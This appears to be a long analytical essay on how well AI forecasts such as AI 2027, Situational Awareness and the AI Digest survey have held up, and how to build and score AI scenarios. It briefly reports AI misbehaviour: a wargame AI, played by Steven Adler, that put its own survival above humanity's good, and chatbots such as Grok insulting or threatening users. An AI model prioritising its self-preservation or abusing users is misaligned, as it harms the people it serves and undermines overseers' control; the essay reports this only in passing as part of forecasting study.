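The team also tried not to choose the most likely event every month, because that would have left out drastic events, which the National Intelligence Council's outlooks omitted. An event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month has about a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027. Lifland thinks the team probably still included too few such events.

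### The grade of February 2026

OpenAI's valuation is an example of a pace ratio (actual speed divided by the scenario's speed). OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so the ratio is 2 ÷ 6, or about one third.

The authors graded many such forecasts in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They concluded that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The results varied a lot:

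- The scenario had AI scoring 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5 per cent, up from 72 when the scenario appeared.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- Computing power grew mostly on schedule, though the authors thought that no company had carried out a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

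The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Because seven of the 15 forecasts were about computing power, the authors averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Counting each forecast equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Their choice is sensible because computing power matters less than what AI can do with it. But they had not announced an averaging rule in April 2025, and the choice changes the grade by up to 26 percentage points.

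An error in a graph caused a similar problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which here means the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a given success rate. At an 80 per cent success rate, progress was 1.04 times as fast as the authors' forecasting model implied for a scenario of this speed. But they had published an incorrectly drawn curve, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve showed. They disclosed the mistake and gave both figures. The 1.04 figure is a better test of their reasoning, while the 0.66 figure is a better test of what they told readers in 2025.

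The lowest ratio, 17 per cent, was for *uplift*, the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. A critic on the website Second Thoughts pointed out that this was the most important component of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. Suppose, for example, they had thought AI was speeding up research by 30 per cent in 2025 and expected this to rise to 50 per cent, but now think it rose from 13 to 33 per cent. The increase is the 20 points they forecast, but measured from the old starting point it is only 3 points out of 20, a ratio of 15 per cent. Uplift could therefore have grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower start. However, Lifland admitted that uplift is partly an educated guess, so the authors were comparing one of their own estimates with another.

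They also used the grade to revise their forecasts. The scenario's rapid phase was due to begin at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, those 21 months would become 32, so the phase would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the phase to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This method assumes that early progress is a good guide to later progress, which is doubtful for a scenario in which AI suddenly starts to improve itself.

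### The grade of August 2026

Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, and used 75 per cent as their working figure. If that pace continued, AI would automate coding in mid-2027.

The authors had changed what they measured, so the rise from 65 to 75 per cent does not mean that progress sped up. They removed the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 and the computing forecasts for late 2025. They also estimated uplift separately for public models and for those the companies used internally, and left out the forecast of the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. Expired forecasts are not much use for measuring current speed, but removing them also removes old misses, such as SWE-bench, from the average. If each forecast counted equally, the February results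 already came to 75 per cent.

Some measures that had lagged behind the scenario later caught up. By May 2026, Lifland thought valuations were close to the $1 trillion that the scenario had forecast for April. This estimate relied on secondary markets, where investors trade shares in private companies; OpenAI's official valuation was still about $850 billion. Valuations tend to jump when a company raises money, so the ratio of one third in October 2025 had been a poor guide to the following months.

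The people who wrote the scenario also produced all these grades. They chose the measures, estimated the ones nobody can observe and decided how to average them. They have been fairly open about this, publishing a spreadsheet, and they graded themselves harshly on uplift. But they also campaign for governments and companies to slow AI development, so they have the same reason to exaggerate as a strategic warning analyst. Other writers have repeated the range of 70 to 90 per cent, but this adds no independent evidence.

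### A later estimate that puts AI ahead of schedule

On 5 November 2026, METR published the findings of its 11-week study of AI research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. This fits METR's figures if the 80 per cent is measured on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. In *AI 2027*, progress reaches this speed five months later. Reality therefore took 19 months to reach a point that the scenario reaches after 24, which gives a pace ratio of about 1.3.

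The result also surprised the authors. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large acceleration by November. They now all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

This ratio should be treated with caution because it covers one quantity at one company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Using 1.4 in the same calculation gives 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3 instead of 1.7, and the five-month lead might then disappear. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic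 redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

Time horizons, by contrast, suggest that AI is behind the scenario. In a central version of the scenario's trajectory, models at the end of 2026 complete coding tasks that take a person 120 hours, or about three working weeks, with 80 per cent success. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd thought models were on track to reach about six hours by the end of the year. The scenario's figure is 20 times higher, a gap that would take about 17 months to close at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo had estimated in the spring. The two results could both be right if AI helps researchers much more than its performance on long, separate tasks suggests. METR's time horizons also become harder to measure as the tasks get longer. But any claim that AI is ahead of or behind *AI 2027* should specify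 the measure.

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder*, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, was late 2029. It moved to mid-2028 in April, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August. A shift of two years in eight months means the first estimate was not very firm, although it is reasonable to update on new evidence.

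The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, agreed with the direction of the November update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting.

### China, the public and rival companies

The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* have mostly done better than those about what people and governments would do. In the scenario, the Chinese government recognises the importance of AI in mid-2026, brings the country's AI projects together and prioritises getting them more computing power. In August its authors saw no sign that this had happened, though they said they were not experts on China. Their technical claims about China were much more accurate. They had put the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's. One composite index showed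 a gap of about four months, but they thought the true gap was probably larger. They also still considered about 12 per cent a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power.

The prediction of consolidation, which has not happened, may be a case of mirror-imaging, or assuming that others think as you do. The authors believe that AI will soon decide which country is strongest, and a government that agreed would probably act as they described. The Chinese government may see AI differently, or may think that competing companies make faster progress.

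The authors said their biggest error was in predicting public salience, or how much attention people pay to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They said that AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier, and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. They may be right, but their impression is weaker evidence than a survey because people who work on AI spend their time with others who talk about it.

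AI 2027 was also wrong about the race between American companies. It puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February 2026 its authors estimated the actual lead at zero to two months. A company with rivals that close behind has less room to slow down for safety than OpenBrain had.

In February the authors judged most of their qualitative forecasts to be on pace, but some were hardly forecasts. One long passage, about companies training models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it, and they admitted it was "an easy one". Another was too vague to settle. They had predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots insulted or threatened users unprompted. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had encouraged some of this behaviour, and the authors could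 not decide whether it counted.

### *What 2026 Looks Like* and *Situational Awareness*

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten says that "He got it all right" and then lists the exceptions. Two events happened earlier than he predicted: the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025. Counted from August 2021, these events took about 14 and 15 months instead of roughly 34 and 41 or more, so their pace ratios are about 2.4 and at least 2.7. Kokotajlo also expected AI propaganda to increase, but it did not.

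This is an impressive record for a scenario written in 2021, especially in predicting export controls, which depended on a government's decision. But the praise comes from a colleague, and nobody has published an assessment of every claim in the scenario. Kokotajlo's later work also gets so much attention partly because the first scenario did well. As with Bywater's novel, readers have little reason to remember the other scenarios written at the time.

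Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. By mid-2026, three of its eight main claims were on track: models could outperform college graduates at much office work, investment had grown even faster than Aschenbrenner expected, and computing power and algorithms were improving at about the forecast rate. Aschenbrenner had expected computing power and algorithms to improve about threefold a year each, which together would multiply *effective compute* tenfold. Nathan Delisle checked this forecast a year after publication and found it roughly right, although individual models were above or below the trend by up to a factor of about three, which is six months of progress at the forecast rate.

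Aschenbrenner's clearest error was about competitors. He expected open models, which anyone can download, to fade as American companies kept their best methods secret. By mid-2026 Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the best private ones, and much cheaper. Much of the essay's policy advice was about protecting secrets to give the United States a lasting advantage. A lead of a few months is not the advantage he described, though it might still matter in an arms race.

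Four other claims were still undecided, including that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that the American government would have a formal project to build such AI by 2027 or 2028.

### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasts with a fixed date are a stricter test than scenarios, whose writers can always say that events are running late. In the AI Digest survey, 421 people, most with fairly short careers in AI, forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. The table uses the median forecasts and results published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The last column shows the actual change divided by the forecast change, which is a pace ratio because both changes cover the same period.

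| Question | At the start | Forecast | Result | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |
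| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1 |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and their large errors were underestimates. Customers spent far more than the forecasters expected, and the public worried far less. The low revenue forecasts are striking because half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Part of the revenue error may come from the starting figure, which was several months old, but Epoch AI found that correcting this figure would not have eliminated the error.

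The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median was 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for model autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. The average Brier score of these medians is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) ÷ 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering "50 per cent" each time. Three related questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by, but their forecasts were less reliable here than on benchmarks.

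The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest record of this kind. It makes about ten predictions a year and grades them publicly twelve months later. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if partial hits count as half. The report notes that most of the predictions were of unusual events, so always predicting that nothing would happen might have scored better but would not have been useful.

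The predictions for the years up to 2024 scored 75 per cent on the AI industry and 63 per cent on research, but only 38 per cent each on geopolitics and investment. Geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, and the six about policy scored 67 per cent, so this is weak evidence that governments are harder to predict. The hardware predictions scored 44 per cent, but the misses the authors mention were about company mergers and a share price, so they don't show that chips are harder to predict than software.

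Many of their misses were predictions that came true late. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. The prediction missed that deadline but had come true by 2022.

### Behind *AI 2027* and ahead of most forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts by different groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what these heads expected in six months took six to eighteen, a pace ratio between one third and 1.

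Todd's own forecasts were too low as well. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

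AI progress can be both slower than in *AI 2027* and faster than almost everyone forecast. Suppose an ability arrives after 40 months, when the scenario had it arriving after 30 and a typical expert expected it after 80. The scenario's pace ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, and the expert's is 80 ÷ 40, or 2. The scenario is wrong by 10 months and the expert by 40. Todd can therefore count *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts while agreeing that events have moved more slowly than in the scenario.

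The scenario's forecasters also expected events to come later than it describes. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely single year for an event and still see a 70 per cent chance that it comes later, because that 70 per cent is spread over many years. A pace ratio somewhat below 1 therefore roughly matches their medians. They deserve credit for this only if readers hold them to those medians, because otherwise they could claim success whether the rapid phase came in 2027 or much later.

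Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic had about $65 billion, which is already more than the scenario's $55 billion for the end of the year. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies combined by the end of 2026 might still turn out too high.

Todd found that cautious forecasters were right about one subject, the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. The economy, like public concern, has changed more slowly than the technology.

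### Comparison with the military record

AI forecasters, like those who wrote about war, have generally been better at predicting what machines would do than how governments would respond. They expected a consolidation in China that has not appeared. This resembles earlier errors about adversaries, such as those in 2022, when analysts knew about Russia's preparations but misread its leaders. The pattern has exceptions, since Kokotajlo foresaw the chip controls, and the forecasters' largest underestimate was of AI company revenue, which depends on millions of customers.

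Military forecasters usually expected too much of the weapons they named, whereas most recent forecasts of AI were too low. The CIA found that ten Soviet weapons arrived later than forecast for every one that arrived early. Information technology has generally been easier to forecast than physical technology, but that alone would not make forecasts too low. A likelier reason is that companies can release a better model within months, while a new missile takes many years to develop and deploy. Todd adds that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 many forecasters, including Todd, did not know whether to expect the faster trend to last.

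The time horizons also differ too much for a fair comparison. Most of these AI forecasts covered one or two years, while the military technology lists covered ten to thirty. The success of forecasts of fast progress over a few years may also be misleading. After the Soviet Union built missiles unusually quickly in the late 1960s, American analysts based their forecasts on that rate and overestimated Soviet forces for more than a decade. Forecasters who now extrapolate from Anthropic's progress in 2026 could make the same mistake, although AI, unlike missiles, may help design its successors.

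None of the reviews of *AI 2027* has counted developments the scenario missed. Counting these considerably lowered the score of the US Army's STAR21 forecasts. The authors checked whether the events they had described happened, but they did not list the most important events in AI since April 2025 and check how many were in the scenario.

No one has been able to test the part of the scenario that made it famous, because the theft of OpenBrain's model, the rapid self-improvement and the vote on slowing down all take place in 2027. The critic at Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion in AI abilities and people who expect slower, messier change do not disagree much about the years before the explosion would happen. Lifland replied that there would be evidence earlier, but that it would need careful interpretation. METR's estimate is probably the best evidence so far, and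 it favours those who expect an explosion. The rest of the record is much less useful for judging the 2027 events. Similarly, a reviewer who checked Hackett's novel in 1984 would have found most of its weapons in service and the two alliances still facing each other across Germany, but would have learned very little about whether the war would start the following August.

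## How to build and score an AI scenario

Kokotajlo and colleagues graded *AI 2027* themselves, partly under rules they chose after publishing it, and nobody has counted the developments it missed. Military forecasters made similar mistakes. Most of these are easy to avoid, but only before publication, because anyone who adds a missing probability or definition later will already know how things turned out.

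### Separate claims about technology, timing and actors

Michael Vickers forecast armed drones for 2020. He was right about the weapon but wrong about the date, since the Americans were using it by 2001. A single score for the whole forecast would hide either the success or the error. Anyone writing an AI scenario should therefore list each claim separately and say whether it is about what a technology can do, when it will do it, or what a government, company or group will choose to do.

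They should also split claims that contain two predictions. The State of AI Report forecast both a backlash against data centres in the United States and an effect on the 2026 elections. Opposition to data centres became a campaign issue, but that did not show an effect on the results, so the forecast was graded "partial". Five of the report's ten forecasts from 2025 got this grade. Its hit rate for that year is 20 per cent if partial hits count for nothing and 45 per cent if they count as half. The State of AI Report also lists cases where its forecasts had the right trend but "the wrong protagonist", such as one about AI on Apple's devices. If the claims were separate, the trend would count as a hit and the choice of Apple as a miss.

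An author can give probabilities for several dates instead of naming one year, for example 20 per cent by the end of 2027, 50 per cent by 2029 and 80 per cent by 2034. This would have helped *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland told AXRP that more readers than expected focused on the year in the title, and that some were annoyed to learn it was not the authors' median. In November 2025, seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website explaining the difference.

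### How Redwood Research made a loose prediction checkable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Anthropic deserves some credit for making such a bold prediction, but it was hard to say what would prove the prediction wrong.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, tried to settle this in late 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work) gives three tests for powerful AI:

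- It can do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- It can do virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely, for almost any one company in most relevant fields.
- It can do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely, and enough copies can run to do perhaps a quarter of such work in America.

The prediction fails if AI clearly can't do any of these things at the start of July 2027. This deadline is generous to Anthropic, since "early 2027" would normally end around April.

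Anthropic did not give a probability. In one place it wrote "we expect", and in its formal submission it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic meant about 50 per cent, and put its own estimate at 6 per cent. With these two numbers, both forecasts can be scored by squared error. The 50 per cent forecast attributed to Anthropic scores 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time. Redwood Research's forecast scores 0.004 if it does not arrive in time and 0.88 if it does.

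A company or government that needs to prepare for powerful AI wants to know before July 2027 whether Anthropic's prediction is on track, so Redwood Research worked backwards from the predicted date of March 2027 to find out what should happen on the way. It started from *AI 2027*, in which comparable AI appears in September 2027. In October 2025, Redwood judged that real AI was about four months behind the scenario, at the level described for June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that level to powerful AI, but Anthropic's prediction left only 17. Each step therefore had to take about 60 per cent as long as in the scenario, a pace ratio of about 1.6.

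| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | not given here | Does virtually all research engineering |
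| February 2027 | not given here | Does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | not given here | Powerful AI |

Redwood Research compared this timetable with its own forecast. It extrapolated existing trends and expected December 2026 to look roughly like the timetable's March 2026. It also specified how new evidence would change its forecast. For example, if engineers were working three times as fast by June 2026, it would raise its probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6 to 15 per cent.

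The results so far seem to fall between the two forecasts. On the trend Redwood Research used, AI would complete three-hour coding tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd's estimate in October was about six hours, which is still far short of tasks that take months. The comparison is rough, because the timetable is about work inside an AI company and Todd's figure comes from METR's test tasks. Redwood Research had said in advance that a result between the two should move its own forecast earlier and probably Anthropic's later.

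This is the best example so far of making a vague AI forecast checkable, but Anthropic never agreed to the timetable. Redwood Research assumed fairly smooth progress. If Anthropic instead expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027, slow progress in 2026 would be weak evidence against its forecast. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish its own intermediate predictions and invited corrections. Scenario writers should publish such predictions themselves, so that critics don't have to guess them.

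Scenario writers should also choose steps that measure what they care about. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Redwood Research thought this had not come true, and that the share of code written by AI was a poor measure anyway. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them only 20 to 40 per cent faster at a time when it probably wrote most of the code they kept.

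### Someone else should play the rival

RAND's economists projected military spending to 2010 without accounting for how rivals would react to each other, and Western experts assumed that Vladimir Putin would weigh an invasion much as they did. Someone writing an AI scenario alone can easily make the same mistakes about Beijing or a competing company. The obvious remedy is to have another person play the rival and try to win, as Paul Van Riper did on the Red side in Millennium Challenge.

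Several groups run small wargames about AI, called tabletop exercises, around a table or online. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising. Players play governments and technology companies racing to build very advanced AI. Each team commits to its moves without knowing what the others will do, and a facilitator decides the results.

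The game's facilitators reported twelve recurring patterns. For example, teams spied on each other almost constantly, companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally, and rivals often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Fighting over Taiwan was fairly common but did not decide the outcome. These patterns are a useful list of things to consider but poor evidence of what is likely, because they come from the recollections of three people who also designed the game and decided the results of players' moves.

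Giving China to another player doesn't remove mirror-imaging either if that player is also European or American. Most players of Intelligence Rising were, and they felt more at ease playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. The facilitators found China "generally more consistent and rational" than the United States in reducing risk, but this may reflect how Western players imagine China more than how China would act. A designer should at least recruit somebody who has studied Chinese policy, and preferably several such people who disagree with each other.

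Before writing *AI 2027*, its team ran about 25 exercises. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes the current version, which lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just automated coding and China has stolen its model. The team chose this date because it was the last point in the story that felt anything like a robust prediction. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war.

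In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI. A dice roll determined its values, and Adler's AI put its own survival above the good of humanity. Rolling dice is sensible when nobody yet knows what an AI will value, since it stops the designers from choosing the same kind of AI every time. But the game took its speed of AI progress from *AI 2027*, so even a hundred games would provide no evidence about that speed.

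RAND uses a different design. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which players act as American officials who learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has already built AGI and asks for help. Nobody plays China, and the script fixes its decision, so the exercise can't show whether China would start the programme. It can show how officials argue about such news, and the six groups split over whether to race China or seek an agreement with it. Rich Girven, writing about RAND's 52 runs of nine such scenarios, says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". That is fair as long as readers don't cite the $200 billion figure as a forecast.

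In one small exercise, mirror-imaging was hardly a risk because the players played themselves. For two hours, three METR researchers kept their real priorities but pretended to have AIs that could do tasks that take a person about 200 hours (METR 2026). They expected to have such AIs in 12 to 18 months, and can then compare how they really work with how they said they would. Someone who plays a foreign government can't easily make that check.

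### Branches in which something disappears

None of RAND's five Soviet cases allowed for the end of the Soviet Union. In an AI scenario, the equivalent could be a leading company going bankrupt, chip supplies from Taiwan stopping, or a training method no longer producing better models. Authors should write at least one branch that removes an actor or condition the main story depends on.

The two endings of *AI 2027* do not do this, since both have the same governments and the same leading company. Lifland told AXRP that the team added the hopeful ending partly so that readers would not think the team was too confident in the grim one. The team also tried to write a good ending that did not depend on a pause of two or three months being enough to make AI safe, but could not find one that seemed realistic. The team learned something from that failure, and might learn as much by removing the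 leading company from the story.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, comes closer. In one scenario, "Plateau", AI reaches technical limits, investment in the United States stalls, and Europe gains ground with smaller, cheaper models. Instead, investment and AI abilities both grew quickly in 2026. The scenario was still worth writing, because a European government that plans only for rapid American progress would be unprepared if investment stalled.

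Detail can also make a branch seem more likely than it is, as it did in Philip Tetlock's experiment on Canada. An author should therefore give each branch a probability before writing its story, and check that the probabilities of the main line and the branches add up to 100%. One or two branches are probably enough.

### Saying what governments are assumed to do

A forecast that AI will automate coding by 2028 could be unconditional, or it could assume that no government slows development. The AI Futures Project's forecasters were unclear about this for more than a year. In August 2026 they admitted that their published notes implied one meaning while some of them had been using the other. They now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible.

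An author can reasonably give either a conditional probability or an overall one, but the two can differ a lot. Suppose an author thinks automated coding by 2028 has a 70 per cent chance if governments stay out and a 20 per cent chance if they intervene, and that the chance of intervention is 20 per cent. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60 per cent. A reader who mistook the 70 per cent for the overall probability would overestimate it by ten percentage points.

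If a forecast assumes no government intervention and a government does intervene, a grader should cancel the claim rather than mark it wrong. Some government is always doing something about AI, so authors could use this rule to excuse wrong forecasts. The scenario therefore needs to define intervention narrowly and in advance, for example as a law or order that stops one of the three largest AI companies from training new models for at least three months. It should also give the probability of intervention as a separate claim, so that a grader can penalize it for missing a major government decision.

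Another kind of scenario recommends a policy. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, calls the group's *AI 2027* descriptive and says its next scenario will be prescriptive. It suggests that people who propose a policy try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, because many proposals fail this test. The later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a way to delay superintelligence, according to Lawfare, a website about law and national security. If governments ignore the plan, its events will not happen, but that will be little evidence about the group's foresight. A grader could still check any stated probability that governments would adopt the plan.

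### A worked scorecard

Suppose somebody publishes a two-year scenario with the following five claims, all due by month 24.

| Claim | Kind | Probability | Came true? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores 95% on a named coding test | Technology | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| AI completes week-long coding tasks four times in five | Technology | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The United States requires a licence to train the largest models | Actor | 70% | No | 0.49 |
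| AI finds a drug that enters human trials within a year | Technology | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| China merges its three leading AI companies | Actor | 50% | No | 0.25 |

The errors add up to 0.95, so the Brier score is 0.95 ÷ 5, or 0.19. That is better than the 0.25 scored by answering "50 per cent" to everything, and it is exactly what a perfectly calibrated author would expect from these five probabilities. But five claims are very few. If the first had failed and the third had come true, the score would have been 0.27, worse than answering "50 per cent" to everything.

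The scores also differ greatly by type of claim, averaging 0.07 for the three technology claims and 0.37 for the two actor claims. This author knows a good deal about AI but was badly wrong about governments, as many of the military forecasters were. The overall average of 0.19 is therefore not a good reason to trust the scenario on what Beijing will do next.

The scenario also has a dated milestone, that a company stops hiring programmers in month 12. In reality this happens in month 16, so the pace ratio is 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75. Some reviewers of technology forecasts use a 30 per cent rule, under which the event had to come within 3.6 months of month 12. That window closed at month 15.6, so the forecast counts as a miss by less than two weeks. The ratio is more informative here, because a forecast would also count as a miss if the event came four years late. If the milestone had still not happened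 by month 24, the grader should record a pace ratio below 0.5 rather than leave the claim out, as Mullins did when comparing dates.

The table doesn't show what the author left out. A grader could count these omissions, as the reviewers of STAR21 did, by asking a few specialists who have not reread the scenario to list the ten most important developments of the two years, and looking for each one in the text. If six are there, the grader should write "four of ten missed" next to the Brier score. The two numbers should stay separate because an event the scenario never mentions has no stated probability to score. Intelligence Rising's designers did something like this informally when they noted that the game was built around the largest technology firms, while smaller start-ups had led much of the real innovation.

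### Graders, frozen texts and baselines

Authors know best what they meant, so graders should consult them, but authors should not grade their own claims. Most AI scenarios so far have been graded by their own authors or by a volunteer, and the volunteers are not always stricter. For example, *Checking in on AI-2027* found progress only about one month behind the scenario in autumn 2025, some six months after the scenario was published. That is a pace ratio of roughly 0.83. The scenario's authors later gave themselves about 0.65 for the year. The two grades cover different claims and periods, so the gap doesn't prove that either is wrong, but fixed grading rules would have made it easier to explain.

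It is better to have two graders who do not work for the author, the sponsor or a company in the story. They should judge each claim independently without seeing its probability, and a third person should settle any disagreements. The graders should publish how often they agreed, as Mandel and Barnes did for Canadian intelligence forecasts. The AI Futures Project pays $100 to anyone who finds an error in its work. This helps, but it only catches errors that people report.

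*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, is one of the more careful efforts by an outsider. It states what evidence would change each verdict, and interprets ambiguous claims as a careful reader in 2024 would have, rather than in whichever way was easiest to defend later. It also warns that concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard tends to cover numbers more than strategy. But it set its rules two years after the essay, when much of the result was known. It also relied heavily on Claude, an AI model made by one of the companies in the AI race, to gather evidence. That probably did little harm, but human graders should check any verdict that affects the company whose model helped to reach it.

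The best time to freeze the text and criteria is just before publication, after a few outsiders have tested the criteria on invented outcomes. If two of them disagree about whether an invented event counts, the wording needs more work. For example, the sceptical *My AI predictions for 2027* predicted that AI would still not produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". AI has since solved a famous problem in mathematics, but to score the prediction, a grader would first have to decide what counts as an accident.

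The frozen version should include the rule for averaging, the source for each measurement and a substitute in case that source disappears. Authors can still correct mistakes in a dated note, as long as the original stays in place and both versions are graded. The AI Futures Project did this with its wrongly drawn curve, but it had not chosen a substitute in advance for its survey of public attention to AI.

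The frozen text also needs to include the weight of each claim, since the AI Futures Project's grade for 2025 depended heavily on the weights. In the invented scorecard, the first two claims are both about coding skill. If the grader averages them and counts them as one claim, the Brier score rises from 0.19 to 0.23, which removes most of the advantage over answering "50 per cent" for every claim. A simple rule is to group claims that would probably succeed or fail together, give each group equal weight, and publish the unweighted score as well.

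A baseline of 50 per cent is too easy to beat for most purposes. For technology, a grader can instead extend the trend of the past year or two. For governments and companies, the grader can predict "no large change", which is harder to beat than it looks, as the National Intelligence Council's outlooks showed. A baseline that gave 80 per cent to each of the three technology claims in the scorecard and 20 per cent to each of the two actor claims would score 0.04, far better than the scenario's 0.19. But I chose those percentages knowing the outcomes, so a real baseline also has to be frozen before the outcomes are known.

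Surveys can provide a baseline for scoring a scenario. The AI Digest survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* has a new round for 2026. A scenario writer could answer the same questions in the scenario and later compare its accuracy with that of the survey forecasts.

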